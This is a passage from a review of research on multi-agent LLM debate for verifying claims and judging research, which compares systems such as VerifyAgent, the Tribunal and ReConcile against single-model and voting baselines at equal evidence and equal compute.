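In a second run, the system received human guidance at six stages. The pragmatist warned that one strategy might take too long, and the contrarian questioned whether the design could detect meaningful differences. The synthesizer narrowed the hypotheses in response. This time the system compared nine procedures, found differences between them and stated the study's limitations. Its own quality gate scored the paper 8.0, compared with 4.0 for the paper full of zeros.

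*AutoResearchClaw* credits the contrarian with helping to expose the faulty design, but the case is better evidence for the human guidance than for the debate. The guidance had explicitly asked the system to verify that the strategies gave different results, which is nearly the same as the contrarian's objection, and part of that guidance arrived at the stage where the hypothesis debate takes place. The contrarian in the unguided run had the same job and apparently missed the problem.

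Results for all ten topics are in the same direction. On topics where both versions produced a valid paper, guidance at those six stages raised the score by 3.21 points, more than twice the loss from removing debate. The two figures come from different experiments, and the guidance consisted of scripted expert messages rather than live responses from researchers.

### VerifyAgent and its list of claims

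*Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) presents VerifyAgent, a system that checks research hypotheses against published papers. This is closer to ordinary claim verification than AutoResearchClaw's debates about its own experiments. VerifyAgent searches for relevant papers and builds a "belief state", a list of claims that bear on the hypothesis, each marked as supported, contested, refuted or unknown. A supported claim must include a word-for-word 120-character quote from a paper's abstract.

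For the coffee study, the list might contain "coffee drinkers fall ill more often" as supported and "coffee causes the disease" as unknown. The advocate looks for evidence that would move unknown claims to supported. The skeptic challenges the supported ones by looking for contrary results, caveats and overgeneralisation. Neither reads the other's arguments, and an arbitrator then updates the list.

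All three roles use the same model, DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters. Eze worries that a debate between copies may be only "self-critique with theatrics", so the system checks whether the two debating roles make overlapping claims. Software converts their claims into lists of numbers that represent meaning, averages the lists for each role and measures how similar the two averages are. If the similarity is above 0.85, both roles run again, each with the other's claims in its prompt and an instruction not to repeat them.

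Eze tested VerifyAgent on 40 hypotheses about language models and compared it with a symmetric debate, in which the advocate and skeptic had identical prompt structures, and with a single model criticising its own work. The average similarity between the roles was 0.852 in VerifyAgent and 0.918 in the symmetric debate. The difference is far too large to be chance, but the guard is built to reduce similarity. Low similarity isn't good in itself, since a skeptic that wrote about an unrelated subject would also have low similarity to the advocate. With an average of 0.852, at least some VerifyAgent runs were still above the level that the guard treats as a failure.

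VerifyAgent marked 22.0% of claims as contested, compared with 15.4% for the symmetric debate and 20.1% for self-critique. Giving the agents opposing roles may have produced more disagreement than the symmetric debate, but VerifyAgent's rate was only 1.9 points higher than that of a single model criticising itself. Eze had no answer key for any of the hypotheses, so the extra objections could be sound criticism or false alarms.

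To test how well the snippets supported the claims, Eze used a separate classifier to estimate the probability that each snippet implied its claim. The average was 0.338 for VerifyAgent and 0.340 for self-critique. Eze also counted links where the snippet and the claim had little meaning in common. These made up 21.7% of VerifyAgent's links and 25.9% of those from self-critique, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.61). Eze calls this a hallucination rate but notes that low similarity does not prove a citation false. A snippet can also be similar to a claim without supporting it, as when a snippet about coffee and lung disease closely matches a causal claim.

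### A stopping rule with little to stop

VerifyAgent holds another round of debate if enough of its list of claims has changed. It divides the number of claims whose status or confidence has changed noticeably by the length of the old or new list, whichever is longer. The debate continues if the result is at least 0.1, so two changed claims out of ten, which give 0.2, are enough. But the program matches claims by their exact wording. If the model rewords all ten, the program finds no matches, records no change and ends the debate.

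In normal use, a researcher answers the system's questions between rounds. In the experiment, the reply to every question was that no more context was available. Eze compared the rule with fixed-length debates.

| | Average rounds | Average model calls | Runs that ended with over 30% of claims unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyAgent's stopping rule | 1.05 | 8.28 | 31 of 40 |
| Always one round | 1.00 | 8.00 | 35 of 40 |
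| Up to three rounds | 2.92 | 19.52 | 34 of 40 |

The stopping rule saved more than half the calls of the three-round version, but only because it nearly always stopped after one round. In 36 of the 40 runs, the empty reply left the list unchanged. The average of 1.05 rounds amounts to two extra rounds across all 40 runs. The stopping rule left four fewer runs unresolved than the one-round version, but the extra rounds can explain at most two of these, so the rest of the difference must have another cause. The experiment shows that the rule stops when nothing new arrives, which is useful, but it hardly tests whether the rule can detect when a real exchange is finished.

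The three-round debates used more than twice as many calls on the same evidence, and in 34 runs they still left more than the allowed 30% of claims unresolved. That fits the results from PROClaim, where accuracy dropped when the debaters could no longer search for new documents.

In one run, all the retrieved abstracts were critical of the hypothesis, and the advocate proposed no supporting claims. This is the right behaviour for a system that has to report missing support, but a single run can't establish how reliable it is. DebateCV's advocate has a fixed stance, so it would have had to argue for the hypothesis anyway.

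### Tournaments and laboratory tests

Google's AI co-scientist uses debate to choose among new hypotheses. According to Eze, its specialist agents refine biomedical hypotheses through tournaments. *AutoResearchClaw* points out that the system does not carry out experiments. People therefore have to test the winning ideas in a laboratory.

A laboratory test has a great advantage over a paper score, because a false hypothesis will fail it even if it is well written. But the test checks only the hypothesis, not the debate that selected it. Suppose scientists test the five hypotheses that a tournament ranks highest and three hold up. That would be impressive if only one in ten of the original candidates was true. If six in ten were true, picking five at random would have done just as well on average.

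To measure what the tournament adds, the scientists would also have to test hypotheses that it ranked low, or ones that a single model chose from the same candidates. Ideally, the people running the experiments would not know which were which. These extra tests are expensive, and laboratories have reason to spend their money on the most promising ideas. A laboratory success can therefore show that a co-scientist produced a useful hypothesis without showing whether its debates helped.

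Other research systems with built-in criticism also lack evidence of what happens when that step is removed. *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents BLAZE, which turns reviewers' objections into tasks for revision or further experiments. The evidence consists of two case studies and a comparison of the files that different systems delivered, none of which removes the criticism step. Yao and colleagues state that these analyses do not establish a general improvement in reliability. They have planned a randomised study with 50 students to test whether AI feedback helps people detect major problems without raising more false concerns. Much of the existing evidence from research systems does not count false concerns.

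### How well models judge research

A research paper's score is only as reliable as the judge that assigns it. *AutoResearchClaw* used a strict checklist to compare its system with rivals. Two AI reviewers read the code, logs and write-up, scored 8 to 11 specific criteria per topic, and re-examined any criterion on which they differed by more than 0.20. The debate ablation used only a single overall score from 1 to 10, and the paper does not specify who or what assigned it. In the T10 case, the score came from the system's own quality gate.

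Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well models make this kind of overall judgement. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart, and a model has to pick the one that researcher preferred.

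Guessing would get 50% right, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would get 77%. The models scored between about 41% and 60%, each with a margin of error of about ten points. Only the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored above chance, and only narrowly. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the best on general tests of AI agents.

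Some of the errors would also affect an evaluator in a debate. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, so an evaluator might favour the advocate or the challenger because it spoke first. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs written for different questions, but its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs written for the same question. Removing the question from the prompt improved the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 points.

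The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong and who had about six minutes per proposal in the first round. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Choosing between proposals also differs from grading a finished paper, where the judge can compare the conclusions with the data.

The human discussions resemble a debate among peers. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preferences matched those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair.

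| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement rose only for strongly confident judgements, by nine points, and there were so few of these (76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after) that the gain could be due to chance. Some discussions corrected plain mistakes, such as a researcher having misread a proposal. Others revealed real disagreement about whether a technique would work, which talking could not settle.

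## Controlled comparisons with the same evidence and the same budget

A debate system may outscore a single model only because it had better documents or more attempts at the answer. Researchers can rule out better documents by using fixed evidence, meaning every procedure gets the same passages and none can search for more. They can rule out extra attempts by giving debate and the method it is compared with an equal budget, meaning about the same number of model calls or tokens.

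Most debate systems use three to five times as many tokens as a single agent, according to *iMAD* (2025). The gap can be wider for models that reason at length before answering. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), on a hard set of school mathematics problems, debate used 22,346 tokens per problem, a single agent used 1,811, and agents that revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's used 12,461. Motger and colleagues found that designers have settled on a narrow range of debates by convention, without systematic comparison, and they call for benchmarks that take cost into account.

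### The Tribunal on 300 claims

Pavlíček and colleagues tested their Tribunal system with fixed evidence and roughly equal budgets. An advocate and a challenger provide quotations, which an auditor judges without knowing which side the proposer took. A program checks the quotations and applies fixed rules to reach a verdict or abstain.

The 300 claims come from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims. Of these, 105 are labelled supported, 105 refuted, 45 not enough evidence and 45 conflicting evidence. The claims are on general topics, such as tourism's share of Kenya's economy. The evidence consists of short answers written by AVeriTeC's annotators, so the test doesn't show how the Tribunal would handle the methods section or results table of a scientific paper.

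For each claim, every procedure used the same packet of passages, usually eight. The packet mixed the annotators' answers about the claim with answers about other claims on similar topics. The main model was Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model with about 9 billion parameters.

An earlier trial shows why fixed evidence was useful. On two sets of 100 claims, the Tribunal could search for more documents and got 47 and 36 claims right, while a single call got 50 and 39. The Tribunal made 12 to 13 calls per claim, and about one run in ten failed to finish. Nobody could tell whether it scored lower because it searched badly or because it misread what it found. With fixed evidence, it needed fewer than four calls per claim and almost never failed to finish.

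| Procedure, all with the 9B model | Right, of 300 | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 186 | 3,754 | 46 |
| Vote of five calls | 196 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 | 111 |
| One call, replaced by the Tribunal's verdict when it reached one | 195 | about 21,000 | 157 |

The combination in the last row gets nine more claims right than one call, a gain of 3.0 percentage points. This is weak evidence for the Tribunal, because a vote gains ten claims with slightly fewer tokens and no advocate, challenger or auditor.

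With 300 claims, the test can reliably detect a difference between the vote and the combination only if it is about five points or more, so it can't show that they are equally good. The vote was right on 15 claims that the combination got wrong, and wrong on 14 that the combination got right. The results are also very noisy, since one call and the vote differed in correctness on 8% of the claims, although the vote changed only the order of the passages.

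### Why the Tribunal alone did worse

Abstaining lowered the Tribunal's score because Pavlíček and colleagues counted each abstention as a verdict of "not enough evidence", which is right for only 45 of the 300 claims.

| How the Tribunal's run ended | Claims | Tribunal right | One call right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a verdict | 166 | 130 | 121 |
| With an abstention | 132 | 34 | 63 |
| With a failure | 2 | 0 | 2 |

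The Tribunal did better than a single call on the claims it decided, but it lost 29 claims by abstaining, more than three times as many as it gained elsewhere.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of claims. The Tribunal can return "conflicting" only if it admits findings on both sides, which happened in just two of 958 verdicts across all its versions. But single calls also did badly on conflicting claims. Without the 45 conflicting claims, the Tribunal was right on 164 of 255, a single call on 179 and the vote on 190.

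The advocate and the challenger proposed 388 findings, and the program admitted 208 of them based on the auditor's reading. Of the rest, the auditor judged that 129 quotations did not show whether the claim was true or false, and that 27 showed the opposite of what the proposer had said. The auditor agreed with the proposer on the other 24, but the program's rules blocked them.

Some of those rules were too strict. One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the packet contained figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Single calls to three different models correctly returned "refuted". In one version of the Tribunal, both proposers quoted the figures and the auditor agreed that they refuted the claim. But the Tribunal abstained because a rule required the claim to state the period of any numerical comparison, and this claim gave no dates. Every other version of the Tribunal also abstained.

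### Repairs and damages

Replacing the single call's verdicts with the Tribunal's corrected 16 wrong answers (repairs) and made seven right answers wrong (damage), for a net gain of nine.

Before the test, Pavlíček and colleagues set a limit of two damaged verdicts for every 100 that the single call got right. All six versions of the Tribunal exceeded it, damaging between 3.8 and 5.1 per 100. In the second set of the earlier trial, the Tribunal damaged no verdicts, but a single call was right on only 39% of those claims, so there were fewer right verdicts to damage.

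A repaired verdict may also rest on bad reasoning. When Pavlíček and colleagues read the repairs in that earlier set, they found faulty arguments in two of the three. Nobody has checked the findings behind the newer verdicts in the same way. The Tribunal's main advantage over a vote is that it leaves a record of quotations for a person to inspect, but how useful that record is depends on how often the quotations justify the verdict.

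### The auditor's model mattered most

Pavlíček and colleagues also gave different models to different roles. Besides the 9B model, they used Qwen 3.5 27B from the same family, Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B.

| Advocate and challenger | Auditor | Right, of 300 | Verdicts issued | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 9B | 164 | 166 | 78% |
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 27B | 153 | 149 | 79% |
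| Qwen 27B | Qwen 9B | 161 | 156 | 81% |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 27B | 156 | 153 | 79% |
| Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B | 164 | 168 | 77% |
| Qwen 27B and Nemotron 30B | Gemma 31B | 161 | 166 | 77% |

The totals are too close to rank the versions, but changing the size of the auditor's Qwen model changed whether the Tribunal was right on 19% to 20% of the claims. Changing the size of the advocate's and challenger's models did so on only 8% to 10%, about as much as reordering the passages does. Nemotron was by far the worst model on its own, with 99 claims right, but using it as the challenger instead of Qwen 27B did no visible harm. The Tribunal reached the same outcome on 95% of claims.

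The Tribunal's design largely explains this result, which seems to leave little for the challenger to do. The challenger can only submit quotations from passages that the auditor reads anyway. It can't answer the advocate or explain why a piece of evidence is weak. Pavlíček and colleagues describe the Tribunal as close to a second judge with the auditor's tendencies. They didn't test a version without a challenger, so the study doesn't measure what the challenger adds. A challenger that can argue might contribute more.

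How readily the auditor reached a verdict also mattered more than its size. On its own, the 27B model got only 156 claims right, 30 fewer than the 9B model, mainly because it answered "not enough evidence" more often (151 times, compared with 93). One claim named two men who had gone to jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The packet described the attack and the jail sentences but didn't name the men. The 9B model judged the claim supported, as the annotators had, while the 27B model answered "not enough evidence" because nothing linked the names to the attack.

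The larger model's reading was stricter, and arguably closer to its instructions, which called for evidence of the whole claim. When it did decide, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller model. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed the instructions with the 9B model, compressed all the models to fit on one machine and switched off their step-by-step reasoning, so the result is weak evidence of how larger models would do under better conditions.

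### An auditor from another family

If the auditor tends to make the same mistakes as the proposers, it will let their errors through. Pavlíček and colleagues expected an auditor from another developer to help. To measure shared mistakes, they used a statistic called error consistency. If two procedures are right with probabilities p and q and their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on a share e of the claims:

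e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Error consistency is (o − e)/(1 − e), where o is the observed share of claims on which two procedures are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. It is 0 when their errors coincide as often as expected by chance, and 1 when their errors always fall on the same claims. For example, two procedures that are each right 60% of the time should match on 52% of claims by chance. If they match on 76%, the error consistency is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

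Single calls to Qwen 27B and Gemma had an error consistency of 0.78, higher than the 0.52 between the two sizes of Qwen. Both larger models were reluctant to decide, so they failed on many of the same claims. Using Gemma as the auditor didn't make the Tribunal's errors more independent. When a single call to Qwen 27B got a claim wrong and the Tribunal reached a decision on it, the Tribunal was also wrong in 32 of 59 cases with Gemma as auditor and in 24 of 52 with Qwen 27B as auditor.

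The largest gain in the study came from pairing a reluctant model with a decisive one. Replacing Qwen 27B's verdicts with those of a Tribunal that had 27B proposers and a 9B auditor raised the score by 10.0 points. That brought the total to 186, the same total the 9B model reached alone with a single call.

### When the evidence is missing

In a second test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed all the annotators' answers about the claim and kept only passages about other claims, so a careful procedure should rarely decide. A single call to the 9B model still decided 43 of the 300 claims, and the Tribunal decided 38, a difference that could be due to chance. With the 27B model as auditor, the Tribunal decided 25, compared with 21 for a single call to the 27B model.

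One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. An unrelated passage in the packet attributed a different statement to "a prank website called React 365". The advocate and the challenger both quoted this as refuting the claim. The 9B auditor agreed, apparently mistaking the website for the source of the vegan claim, and the Tribunal returned "refuted". The quotation passed the program's check because it was genuine, but the check can't detect when a passage is about something else. The 27B auditor rejected the same quotation.

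Not all of these verdicts were baseless, since 28 of the Tribunal's 38 matched the annotators' verdict. Some of the unrelated passages may have been relevant after all, and the models may have answered from memory. Still, the Tribunal's quotation requirement did not reliably stop it from deciding claims without proper support. Replacing the single call's verdicts with the Tribunal's led to 15 more decided claims.

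### A panel that reads and replies

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested a panel whose agents respond to each other, unlike those in the Tribunal. The panel has a skeptic as challenger, an advocate, and a "domain expert" who checks whether the evidence covers every detail of the claim. All three are copies of GPT-5.5 Chat and receive the same evidence. They first judge the claim separately, then read one another's arguments and may change their verdicts, for a total of six model calls.

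The task is to decide whether a claim is grounded, meaning that it follows from the supplied evidence, whether or not it is true. Half of the examples in each of the six datasets are grounded. A fixed rule accepts any verdict that at least two agents share. If no two agents agree, the skeptic can veto the claim. Otherwise the panel abstains, which counts as an error.

| Dataset | What the system checks | One agent (GPT-5 mini) | Panel (GPT-5.5 Chat) | Difference in points |
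|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | Claims against slightly edited Wikipedia text | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 |
| Composed | Four claims joined together, all of which must hold | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 |
| RAGTruth | Model answers against retrieved documents | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 |
| HaluEval | Answers to questions | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia claims against cited sources | 82.8% | 80.9% | −1.9 |
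| SciFact | Scientific claims against abstracts | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 |

The single agent and the panel used different models, so these differences are not effects of debate alone. Ji calls the difference in models the study's largest limitation. On VitaminC, a single call to GPT-5.5 Chat might have scored at least as well as the panel. The panel also made six calls and the single agent only one, so the comparison controls for evidence but not for budget.

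The differences for RAGTruth, HaluEval and WiCE could be due to chance. The difference for Composed is statistically reliable but has little practical value, because both systems rejected nearly everything and scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

SciFact is the most relevant dataset for scientific claims, and it is where the panel fell furthest behind the single agent. Chen, Tsai and Peng's health system also lost 2.4 points on SciFact when they added a debate. However, the panel's SciFact score ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending on the order in which its agents spoke, and with the best order it almost matched the single agent. The first speaker tended to pull the others towards its side, so the panel rejected more claims when the skeptic spoke first.

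Ji also repeated the comparison on three datasets with a reasoning model as the single agent. The panel was then 1.3 points behind on VitaminC and 2.3 behind on WiCE and RAGTruth. The published figures imply panel scores of 89.6%, 71.1% and 60.1%, quite different from the scores above, although Ji describes only the single agent as having changed. Ji doesn't say whether the panel used the reasoning model as well. If it did, this would be a fairer test of debate, and the result would be slightly negative.

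### New evidence or a shifted threshold

Discussion can change a verdict in two ways. Agents may notice a relevant detail or draw a new inference, which Ji calls evidence expansion. Or they may become more or less willing to accept the same evidence, which Ji calls recalibration. In the coffee example, pointing out an overlooked table of smokers would be evidence expansion, and deciding that 64 cases against 28 is enough after all would be recalibration.

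Recalibration changes how strict the panel is. A more lenient panel accepts more grounded claims but also more ungrounded ones, which raises accuracy if the panel was too strict and lowers it if the strictness was already about right. The next table shows how the panel differed from the single agent on each kind of claim.

| Change in percentage points | Grounded claims accepted | Ungrounded claims rejected |
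|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | +18.0 | −1.1 |
| RAGTruth | −6.7 | +10.7 |
| WiCE | −8.0 | +4.1 |
| SciFact | −7.1 | −1.7 |

The RAGTruth and WiCE results fit a stricter pass mark, since the panel rejected more of both the grounded and the ungrounded claims. On VitaminC, the panel accepted many more grounded claims but almost no more ungrounded ones, which looks more like better judgement than greater leniency. On SciFact, it did worse on both kinds, which a change in the pass mark can't explain unless some of the errors were abstentions. Since the models differ, any of these changes could come from the model instead of the discussion.

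The evidence from within the panel is better because the model stays the same. Ji measured how much each second-round argument differed in meaning from everything in the first round. The median distance was 0.068 on a scale where 0 means no difference, so most second-round arguments largely repeated the first round. However, this measure can miss small but decisive changes, such as a corrected number that barely alters an argument's general meaning.

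Ji then had a model rewrite the agents' instructions to see whether better wording would help. The best version raised accuracy on 120 new examples from 53.3% to 59.2%. It fixed seven errors, all cases where the panel had previously abstained, and introduced none. The rewritten instructions changed the skeptic's decision threshold by telling it to accept paraphrases and direct inferences, and to reject unsupported claims instead of abstaining. After correcting for the fact that seven versions were compared, the improvement could be due to chance, although a second set of 120 examples showed a similar gain. The panel got 49 of the first 120 examples wrong with every set of instructions.

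The advocate and the domain expert also made very similar mistakes, with a correlation between their errors of 0.67 to 0.93, depending on the dataset. The skeptic's errors were less correlated with the advocate's, at 0.38 on SciFact and 0.29 on WiCE. But the majority rule is applied before the skeptic's veto, so the other two can outvote the skeptic on the datasets where it differs most from them.

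One result suggests that reading earlier arguments helps. On WiCE, the panel scored 83.6% when agents could read the full previous round and 78.8% when they couldn't. Both versions used the same model and evidence, so this comparison isolates the effect of the exchange better than the main one does. But it is a single test on one dataset, and Ji didn't compare the panel with a majority vote of six calls.

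### Early results at equal cost

Soon after the first debate experiments, researchers began to question how many model responses debate requires. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the peer debate of Du and colleagues on 1,319 school mathematics problems, using the same instructions and a version of GPT-3.5. The original study had used 100 problems and compared debate with a vote among three responses, although three debating agents produce six responses after one round of discussion and nine after two.

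| Responses from the model | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate scored higher than a vote among three independent answers, but lower than a vote among as many answers as the debate used. A second round of discussion added nothing, while three more independent answers raised the vote's score by nearly three points. Huang and colleagues conclude that this kind of debate is better understood as another way of finding a consistent answer than as criticism. Choi and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion when they separated the effect of voting from that of discussion.

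*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared several debate methods with simpler ones on seven sets of questions and recorded what each cost. Debate didn't reliably beat voting, and the results depended heavily on the settings. The adversarial debate of Liang and colleagues did worst on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, scoring at most 58% compared with 60% for a single agent. Its challenger, the "devil", was told to disagree even when the first answer was right, and the final answers were worse than the first agent's initial ones.

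Smit and colleagues then told the devil to agree 90% of the time, and this debate became the best method on MedQA. They had chosen the figure using 376 questions from the same dataset, so the final test was not fully independent. The best setting also depended on the questions, since more disagreement helped on 50 puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. A challenger that must always object is therefore useful when the first answer is probably wrong but harmful when it is probably right, and a fact-checker rarely knows in advance which is the case.

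A better prompt can also replace discussion. In *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a single agent with a strong prompt performed almost as well as the best discussion method on a wide range of reasoning tasks. Discussion did better only when the prompt contained no worked example.

One exception is the error-detection study by Chen and colleagues, in which collaborative debate scored higher than voting when both used the same number of tokens, though the score favours methods that flag more suspected errors.

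### Two studies from 2026 that disagree

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs, including debate. Each question required combining several facts about the world. Every system had the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers, so a debate had to divide its allowance among its agents. The figures below are averages over four models and two sets of questions.

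| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Debate | Several independent answers, then a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Except at the smallest token limit, which is too low for useful reasoning, the single agent did at least as well as debate on average. It also tended to use fewer tokens, because the limit was only a maximum. With a limit of 10,000 tokens on one set of questions, Qwen3-30B used about 1,300 alone and scored 26.3%, while its debates used about 4,100 and scored 24.0%. Debate scored higher in some cases, such as with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions and a limit of 5,000 tokens. There, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent scored 41.9%, or 45.5% when the prompt asked the agent to weigh several interpretations first.

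Tran and Kiela support their result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If Y is the right answer, C is everything a single agent can see, and M is a set of messages produced from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can't contain more information about the answer than the material behind them, so an ideal reader of C would never do worse than an ideal reader of M.

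Debate may still help because real models don't always make good use of the evidence they are given. The challenger's remark about smoking adds no information to a packet that already contains the smoking table, but it may make an evaluator look at the table. The debate theorems of 2018 also concern a judge who can't work through everything alone. Tran and Kiela accept that a single agent can lose its advantage when it uses its context badly. When they replaced 70% of a model's reasoning text with random tokens, a multi-agent design that divides the question into steps did better than a single agent. They didn't run this test on debate.

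Their debates also contained very little argument, so the study tests a second opinion more than an exchange of arguments. Each agent was instructed to output only its final answer. The other agent then criticised that answer but output only an improved answer, and the judge chose between the two without seeing any reasons.

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions and measured compute by estimated running time, which includes the time a model needs to read the other agents' answers. A single call to the model scored 64.3%. With similar estimated running times, a vote among ten answers scored 68.7% and a debate among four agents scored 70.0%.

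The lead of 1.3 points is 13 questions, and each score has a margin of error of about three points. Wunderlich and colleagues also picked the best result from many configurations on the same questions. This gave debate more chances to score high by luck, because a debate can vary in both the number of agents and the number of rounds, while a vote varies only in the number of calls. More agents helped up to four, but more rounds didn't help reliably. The best method, at 71.4%, was a "mixture of agents", in which several copies draft answers and later copies merge them, without any copy having to object to anything.

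The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they compare debate with different things. Tran and Kiela mainly compared it with a single agent using a longer chain of reasoning. Wunderlich and colleagues mainly compared it with a vote, because their model had no separate reasoning stage and could use extra computation only through extra calls. Tran and Kiela also tested several independent answers with a judge choosing among them, and debate beat that method on average at every limit below 10,000. In some settings, debate may therefore be a slightly better use of extra calls than independent answers, but a reasoning model may do better still by thinking longer in a single call.

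The larger model did better in Wunderlich and colleagues' study but worse in the Tribunal study. In the first, every method scored below 53% with Llama 3.1 8B, far behind a single call to the 70B model. In the second, Qwen 27B did worse than Qwen 9B at checking claims. One difference is that a fact-checker can decline to decide, which is how the 27B model lost most of its points, while a multiple-choice question forces the model to pick an answer.

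## Experiments on diversity: different roles, models and sources

The agents in a debate can differ in their instructions, their underlying model or the documents they read, and designers describe all three as diverse perspectives. In the coffee case, a copy of the advocate's model may mention smoking if it is prompted to answer as an epidemiologist. A model from another developer may mention it without that prompt. Neither model can supply the table of smokers, but an agent that searches a different collection of papers might find it.

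Tran and Kiela's theorem implies that only new documents add information, not new roles or models. Those can only help the evaluator make better use of the information it already has.

### Different roles for one model

In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2025), Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested five debate methods on nine sets of questions, with about six model calls per question. In one method, by Liang and colleagues, an "angel" proposes an answer and a "devil" opposes it before a judge. The table shows averages for GPT-4o-mini on the seven sets that don't involve programming.

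| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 74.0% |
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | 79.0% |
| Vote among step-by-step answers | 80.4% |
| Debate among peers without roles | 77.7% |
| Debate among three personalities, such as "diligent" | 75.4% |
| Debate with fixed roles, then a vote (ChatEval) | 78.2% |
| Debate with roles chosen for each question, then a judge (AgentVerse) | 76.7% |
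| Angel and devil, then a judge | 71.3% |

The best debate with roles scored half a point higher than the debate without them, and the debate between the angel and devil scored lower than a single direct answer. These methods also differ in how the agents communicate and who decides, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the roles, but it provides no evidence that roles reliably help.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how many wrong answers each system corrected and how many right answers it made wrong, compared with a direct answer. The angel-and-devil debate, ChatEval and AgentVerse did a lot of both. The other two debates changed fewer answers in either direction. Role prompts may therefore make a system more likely to change its answers without making it better at identifying the wrong ones. Smit and colleagues' milder devil did better on medical questions, which also suggests that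 a fixed stance is too crude an instruction.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Psychologists have compared people who are told to disagree with people who sincerely disagree. *how to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered a compensation case and read arguments that seemed to come from other members of their group but were scripted by the experimenters. On the first ballot, two members agreed with the participant that compensation should be low, while a third either agreed too or argued for high compensation. Some participants believed that this dissenter was sincere, and others read the same arguments knowing that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and researchers counted the thoughts and coded whether they were the participant's own.

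Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison of devil's advocates and sincere dissenters, the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. Their own experiment measured the quantity and quality of participants' solutions and varied what participants knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion, which could match the assigned position, contradict it or remain unknown. The sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate.

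The scripted arguments were the same, so the difference must come from what the listeners believed about the speaker. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

A language model may not have sincere opinions, but an agent that independently reached a different verdict is closer to a sincere dissenter than one whose prompt requires it to object. Researchers could test whether this difference matters by giving an evaluator the same objection twice and changing only its stated source. The human results don't predict what would happen, partly because they concern the ideas people had, not whether their final decisions were right. More ideas would help a group that has overlooked smoking, but they could also lead a group away from a correct verdict.

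### ReConcile and its three developers

In *ReConcile*, Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) held an early debate among models from different developers: ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2. Each model gave an answer, an explanation and a confidence level, then read the other models' responses and revised its answer for up to three rounds. A vote weighted by confidence decided the final answer.

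The mixed panel scored 79.0% on 100 yes/no questions from StrategyQA, which require several unstated reasoning steps. Three copies of ChatGPT using the same procedure scored 72.2%. This gap overstates the benefit of mixing because the mixed panel also had stronger members: Claude 2 scored 73.7% alone, compared with 67.3% for ChatGPT. A fairer test would have used three copies of Claude 2 with the same procedure.

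A vote on the three models' first answers scored 74.3%, barely more than Claude 2 alone. The score rose to 79.0% after two rounds of discussion, so the discussion seems to have improved accuracy beyond what voting alone achieved.

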